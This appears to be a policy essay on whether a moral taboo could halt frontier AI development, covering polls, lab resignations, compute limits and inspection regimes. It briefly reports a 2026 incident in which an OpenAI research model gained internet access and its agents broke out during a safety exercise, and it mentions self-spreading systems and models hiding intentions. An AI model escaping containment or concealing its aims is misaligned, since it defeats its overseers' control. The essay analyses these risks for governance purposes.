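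Newspaper headlines reflect what journalists and their sources argue about, so they are poor evidence of what the public believes. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, stresses in an introduction to her *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the people who moralize AI are a minority, even if a loud one.

Most other objections weaken as the technology improves. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarizes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58 percent when asked about AI that outperformed people at lower cost. A few occupations, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was.

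*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result in a study of 589 Americans and 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses seemed. Unnaturalness and dishonesty could support a lasting stigma, but applications would tend to become more acceptable as their perceived benefits grew.

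All of this research concerns the use of AI. People who despise AI art object to the person who passes it off as their own, and may have no opinion about the engineers who trained the model. The existing moral condemnation is therefore aimed at the wrong stage for a campaign against development, much as the nuclear taboo was.

### The autumn of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October and now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. No law required these halts in development. But OpenAI treated the problem as one of engineering by stopping to repair its containment, and the pause did not commit it to the view that the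 work was wrong.

Some insiders condemned the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* describes the surge of public attention that followed. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". The company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

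On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It comes closer than any other appeal that autumn to a deliberate use of stigma, because it treats working for certain employers as something a conscientious person should not do. It also carries a risk, illustrated by the history of behaviour genetics, that only people who worry about safety will leave, so that nobody who shares their concern remains at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judges current models to be low-risk.

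Many more employees have asked for restraint while keeping their jobs. In July more than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Several endorsed the Sanders bill. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He evidently believes a law would do more than his resignation, which is reasonable if a rival would hire his replacement.

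The heads of the laboratories have made a similar argument about one another. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects their statements from early 2026. Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on the same condition. In Grace's game, they are players who would abstain if they expected the others to. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

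Amodei opposes a general pause and wants narrower restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

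Sacks's charge makes lab leaders' warnings somewhat less credible, whether or not it is true. Berg and the mirror-life scientists were believed partly because they asked for limits on work they wanted to do. Lab leaders also stand to lose something from a slowdown, but they are still racing, and they could profit from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet, so listeners can take their warnings as either a confession or a business strategy. It is also hard to make a job shameful when the industry's leaders present themselves as its responsible critics.

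### Talent, money and customers

In 2023, an evolutionary psychologist predicted a moral backlash against AI and expected the stigma to drain the field of workers, money, suppliers and customers. Three and a half years later, the evidence mostly contradicts this prediction.

Funding is the clearest case in which stigma seems not to have taken hold. Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and much of it comes from the companies' own earnings, so it is only indirect evidence of outside investors' attitudes. But firms that expected their banks or shareholders to treat AI like tobacco would be unlikely to plan to increase spending by some 80 percent in a year.

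More than a billion people use AI. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which Americans took a very negative view of AI while using it more than ever. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries. Wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". If fear worked like stigma, one would expect more fearful countries to use AI less, though rich countries may simply have more of both fear and use. The moralizers that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied do seem to abstain, but there are too few of them to reduce overall use much.

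The evidence on talent is thinner. The named resignations are few compared with the 1,100 employees who signed a letter and stayed, and nobody seems to have counted the researchers who turned down a job on moral grounds. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show that money was not short. They could also mean that employers had to compensate people for doing disreputable work, but competition for a few sought-after researchers is a much simpler explanation in this case.

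Data centres have become a more practical target for opponents of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49 percent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 percent supported one. Sanders and Bannon both campaign against them. Local protests raised the cost of American nuclear plants, and protests against data centres could slow AI development in the same way, even if few people think it immoral. But residents who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills have no objection to a model trained in another state, and a developer can look for a town that wants the tax revenue.

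AI laboratories may eventually find it harder to recruit, because over the next decade they will hire from a generation that has doubts about the technology. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57 percent of those aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those over 64. Gallup (2026) also finds young adults becoming more sceptical of AI, even as they take it up.

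## Whether the precedents apply to frontier AI

Frontier AI differs from cloning, gene editing and nuclear tests in ways that could make a stigma on its development harder to create and easier to break. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the comparison, which are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that companies do much of the work. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

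### The comparison with human cloning

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. His essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites human cloning, heritable gene editing and above-ground nuclear tests as cases in which a moratorium became a lasting ban. He opposed such a pause because he thought maintaining it for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

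A critic replied that if people accepted that advanced AI would probably cause extinction, a strong taboo would make a police state unnecessary. The critic argued that the world had avoided human cloning without one. Matthew Barnett agreed that a taboo might halt AI for decades but thought this improbable, because AI differs from cloning in several ways.

Building AI could bring a much larger reward than cloning a person. A successful cloner gets a child with copied genes, whereas a country that defied an AI ban might, in his view, become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares such a country to a tax haven. Governments broadly agree that tax havens cost them revenue but have failed to get rid of them, even though the reward for defecting is much smaller than it would be with AI.

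Yudkowsky and Soares answer on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise uses game theory to question whether a pause goes against a state's self-interest. As in Grace's game, though, this argument works only if rivals agree about the danger, since a player who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent still expects to gain seven units by building alone. Matthew Barnett found the arguments for catastrophe abstract and unconvincing. A taboo might restrain people who doubt the danger, but it would have to outweigh the very large reward they expect.

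Well-funded companies are also already trying to build advanced AI, which he believed was never true of cloning. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to the research group Epoch AI. The critic pointed out that eugenics was popular in polite society until the Nazis came along. Stigma can therefore defeat an established practice, but the stigma against eugenics followed an enormous crime, and eugenics had no customers paying billions for it.

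Another difference is that AI runs on graphics chips, which people also use for video games. Matthew Barnett therefore thought a taboo would have to extend to many things people consider harmless. The critic replied that governments would only need to ban huge concentrations of chips, at least at first. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The sites are also visible, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them with satellite images and building permits.

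However, observers who can see a data centre cannot tell what it is being used for. Most AI computing power is probably used outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI, and some owners rent out capacity. Unlike a nuclear test site, which has one purpose, a data centre can train a forbidden model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Stigma would therefore have to attach to the training run, which outsiders cannot see.

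Copying may be the most important difference. Every clone needs new eggs and another pregnancy, so a single breach produces few children. When He Jiankui broke the norm on gene editing, three children were born and the norm survived. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) reports that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the strongest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. These models trail the best closed ones by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One rich defector might therefore be enough to spread a forbidden capability.

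Training is the best stage to forbid, since nobody can copy a model that does not exist, but it keeps getting cheaper. Matthew Barnett estimated that training a human-level system might eventually take only as much computation as $1 million bought in 2023. Even if a ban made chips 1,000 percent more expensive, he thought, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. A critic expected governments to halt chip development too before that became a problem. A norm against large training runs would then depend on a second norm against improving chips, even though better chips have many buyers and no obvious victims.

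Finally, few people feel disgust at a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the public associates nuclear power with ruined cities and AI with benign tools such as ChatGPT. The critic expected this to change once AI controls robots that can do people's jobs. Fear of job loss is widespread. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. About as many Americans want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control.

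But governments can reduce anger about lost jobs with money or new work, whereas nobody can compensate people for their revulsion at cloning. People would also direct this anger mainly at employers and the systems that replace workers, so a self-driving truck may provoke more outrage than an experimental model in a laboratory, even if the model is much more dangerous.

### What exactly would be taboo

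People who want to restrain AI have long disagreed about what they are asking for. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, says that everyone in it thought AI was dangerous but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. The most common interpretation was a ban on models trained with more computation than GPT-4. A taboo needs a clearer boundary than a policy, because ordinary people have to recognize a violation and condemn it without a hearing.

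Superintelligence is the candidate for a taboo with the plainest moral meaning, since people can understand why nobody should build a machine that could overpower everyone. But it is hard to say when a system qualifies, and by the time one does, the danger has arrived. One draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. That gives the ban a margin of safety, but it again raises the question of what counts, this time for activities.

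AI that improves AI is closer to the process that many people fear, in which each system helps to build a stronger one. In November, Casar, the co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summed up its aim as "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. The act's text is less clear. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. It bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

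Current models may already have that capacity. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether doubling counts as "greatly", but the sponsors themselves have said that today's models can automate research. A taboo can still form after leading companies have crossed the line, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But campaigners would be asking companies to give up a working method, which is harder than asking them never to adopt it.

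A limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks like the most precise option. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for such a limit. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The others come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

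DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A company that wanted to train a new model on the same scale would be a borderline case under these limits.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires approval or monitoring above | A new run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | Below the limit |
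| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Below both limits |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Below both limits |

The same work would be an international offence under one proposal and subject to training limits under the other three. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also restrict how fast a data centre may compute. The strictest training limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The US–China agreement sets a low limit, on the view that setting it too high would do immense harm.

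A fixed limit on computation also becomes less meaningful over time. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would then need only 10²⁴ in about six years at the slowest rate, or in less than two at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas the nuclear test ban prohibits any explosion, so its boundary never has to move.

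People would probably not feel horror at an AI trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and indifference at one trained with 9 × 10²³. But a norm whose moral force comes from elsewhere can still use a numerical threshold, as the ban on blinding lasers did with 20/200 vision. The most promising approach is probably to stigmatize building superintelligence, and perhaps letting AI design its successors, and to treat the compute limit as an administrative rule that keeps everyone well away from both.

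### Harm before anyone uses the model

A taboo on using AI would be easier to establish than one on development because the public already objects to many uses of AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined society with such a taboo. Narrow systems, such as social media algorithms, are allowed to affect the public on their own. Artificial general intelligence is allowed only to suggest actions for a person to approve, or to act alone in contained settings that affect only people who have consented. It is not allowed to run a robot in the street or post online without a person's approval. Even in this scenario, deciding which systems count as general is always a judgment call.

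The nuclear taboo could apply only to use, not development, because a warhead in storage does little until somebody fires it. An AI system already acts during training and testing. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 happened during a safety exercise, so a norm that applied only after release would not have covered it.

A company can also use a model internally for months without releasing it. If the model does AI research, the company may build a much more dangerous successor before the public knows the first one exists. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore forbids anyone to possess, fund or internally deploy a covered system.

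A developer cannot reliably undo the training of a dangerous model. Developers routinely spread copies across many chips and save versions during training, and according to Peter Barnett, no one has solved the problem of proving to a rival that every copy is gone. Other governments would have to watch every group of chips capable of running the model, which is much harder than watching the few large enough to train it. A norm requiring secure containment during training would reduce the danger of escapes, but it would still permit internal research and leave the copies in existence.

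### Combining a norm with inspection

Stigma restrained the Soviet Union's germ weapons research much less than its atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could detect. Proposals for an AI agreement therefore try to make violations visible. Under the proposed US–China agreement, governments would move any group of more than 16 H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones above the limit. Governments would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade the checks.

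Koopmanschap and Barten studied eight such proposals and divided enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop known sites from cheating, keep new chips from disappearing, and find sites that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could manage the first two, since inspectors can shut down a known site and very few companies make advanced chips, but they see finding hidden sites as the weak point.

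Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which needs some ten megawatts of power and distinctive cooling equipment. This figure comes from one study, in which software that searched satellite images found every larger site in its sample and missed every smaller one. But a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends half its time on useful work, that container could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under eight months. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

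They do not conclude that enforcement is hopeless. Public information already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably detect is about 600 times the 16-chip limit, so enforcing that limit would depend on sales records, chip tracking and informants.

Research restrictions would depend on informants even more, because a new training method leaves no trace visible to satellites. Stigma could add most to an agreement here, by leading researchers to refuse the work and report colleagues who do it. But the people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment kept quiet, so disapproval alone may not produce reports. The agreement adds whistleblower protections and interviews with researchers. Few people can advance the frontier, and Peter Barnett thinks this would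 make it hard to recruit the best of them for a secret programme unnoticed.

He acknowledges that the major powers may find intrusive inspection politically unacceptable, especially at military sites. He cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those treaties limited weapons that both governments already considered dangerous. The US–China agreement's drafters admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

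### The argument that the window is closing

Norms usually take a long time to form. Governments took most of a century after the first use of gas to ban its development. Peter Barnett argues that they may have much less time with AI, and examines how they might lose the ability to restrain it before they want to. His paper is partly a defence of his own plan, since he helped to write the US–China agreement and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt.

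He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are better training methods, a new and more efficient approach to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a system that can survive and spread without people. The wide spread of chips or growing public dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. Corporate lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspections are easier to reverse, and a change in public opinion could remove them.

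Restraint could become impossible without anyone noticing. He therefore recommends relatively cheap steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated and developing ways to monitor them, so that governments can decide later whether to call a halt.

The 15 pathways are one researcher's judgments, and the evidence on hardware is mixed. The share of computing power held by the five largest owners has risen. But Peter Barnett is concerned about the number of chips held by everyone else, which is growing quickly in smaller countries, and a hidden project would need only a small fraction of the total. His case is strongest on training methods, because researchers cannot unlearn a published technique. If he is right, a stigma that takes twenty years to become strong enough might come too late to stop development.

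### The costs of stigmatizing AI development

Stigma could leave AI development to people who care less about the dangers, as could Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to quit. Stigma in one country could likewise leave development to countries that care less. The US–China agreement's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

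Some people already refuse to work on making AI more capable because they think it is wrong. One argument for refusing is that a company cannot easily replace its best researchers, so their departure may slow it down more than their presence made it careful. Refusal could be worthwhile if the losses were large and spread across rival companies, but nobody has measured them. It would do little about rivalry between countries, since a stigma that is strong in America and weak in China mainly restrains Americans. The agreement's drafters therefore insist that a halt must cover every country.

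Another danger is secrecy, because a laboratory that expects condemnation has a reason to say less about what its models can do. Nuclear history suggests this would be harmful. In a study that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages deliberation within organisations and undermines the trust governments need to cooperate. Researchers might also move to countries that refuse inspections.

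However, secrecy is hard for a company that needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and talented recruits. It is also bad for business, since a company cannot sell a model without revealing that it exists. Legal protection for whistleblowers and for companies that report accidents promptly would discourage secrecy, as would condemning concealment as well as dangerous training. Secrecy would become a greater concern as training became cheap enough to hide.

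Stigma could also divide opinion by party. When a norm is associated with one party, the other has a reason to defy it, and the best-known bill comes from two left-wing politicians. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split over slowing down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over China.

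The partisan division is not yet firm. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the speed of AI in both parties, and few Americans think either party handles the subject better. Casar thinks a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win Republican support. A narrower bill might also win over people such as Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies who opposes the existing bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but not a permanent ban that one country adopts alone.

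A successful stigma might also be hard to lift. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany, where a three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent exit. A pause on AI might be extended by default, since nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. People who feared for their jobs would also have a reason to keep it. Meanwhile developers would go on accumulating chips, so capabilities might jump as soon as the pause ended, giving people another reason not to end it. The world could miss out on cures for diseases that advanced AI might have helped to find.

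Yudkowsky and Soares would exempt medical AI, with oversight, and would let people keep the chatbots they have. Some halts end, as the one on recombinant DNA research did, but that one was a precaution from the start. If campaigners taught the public to regard AI development as abhorrent, they might find it much harder to persuade people later that some of it had become safe.
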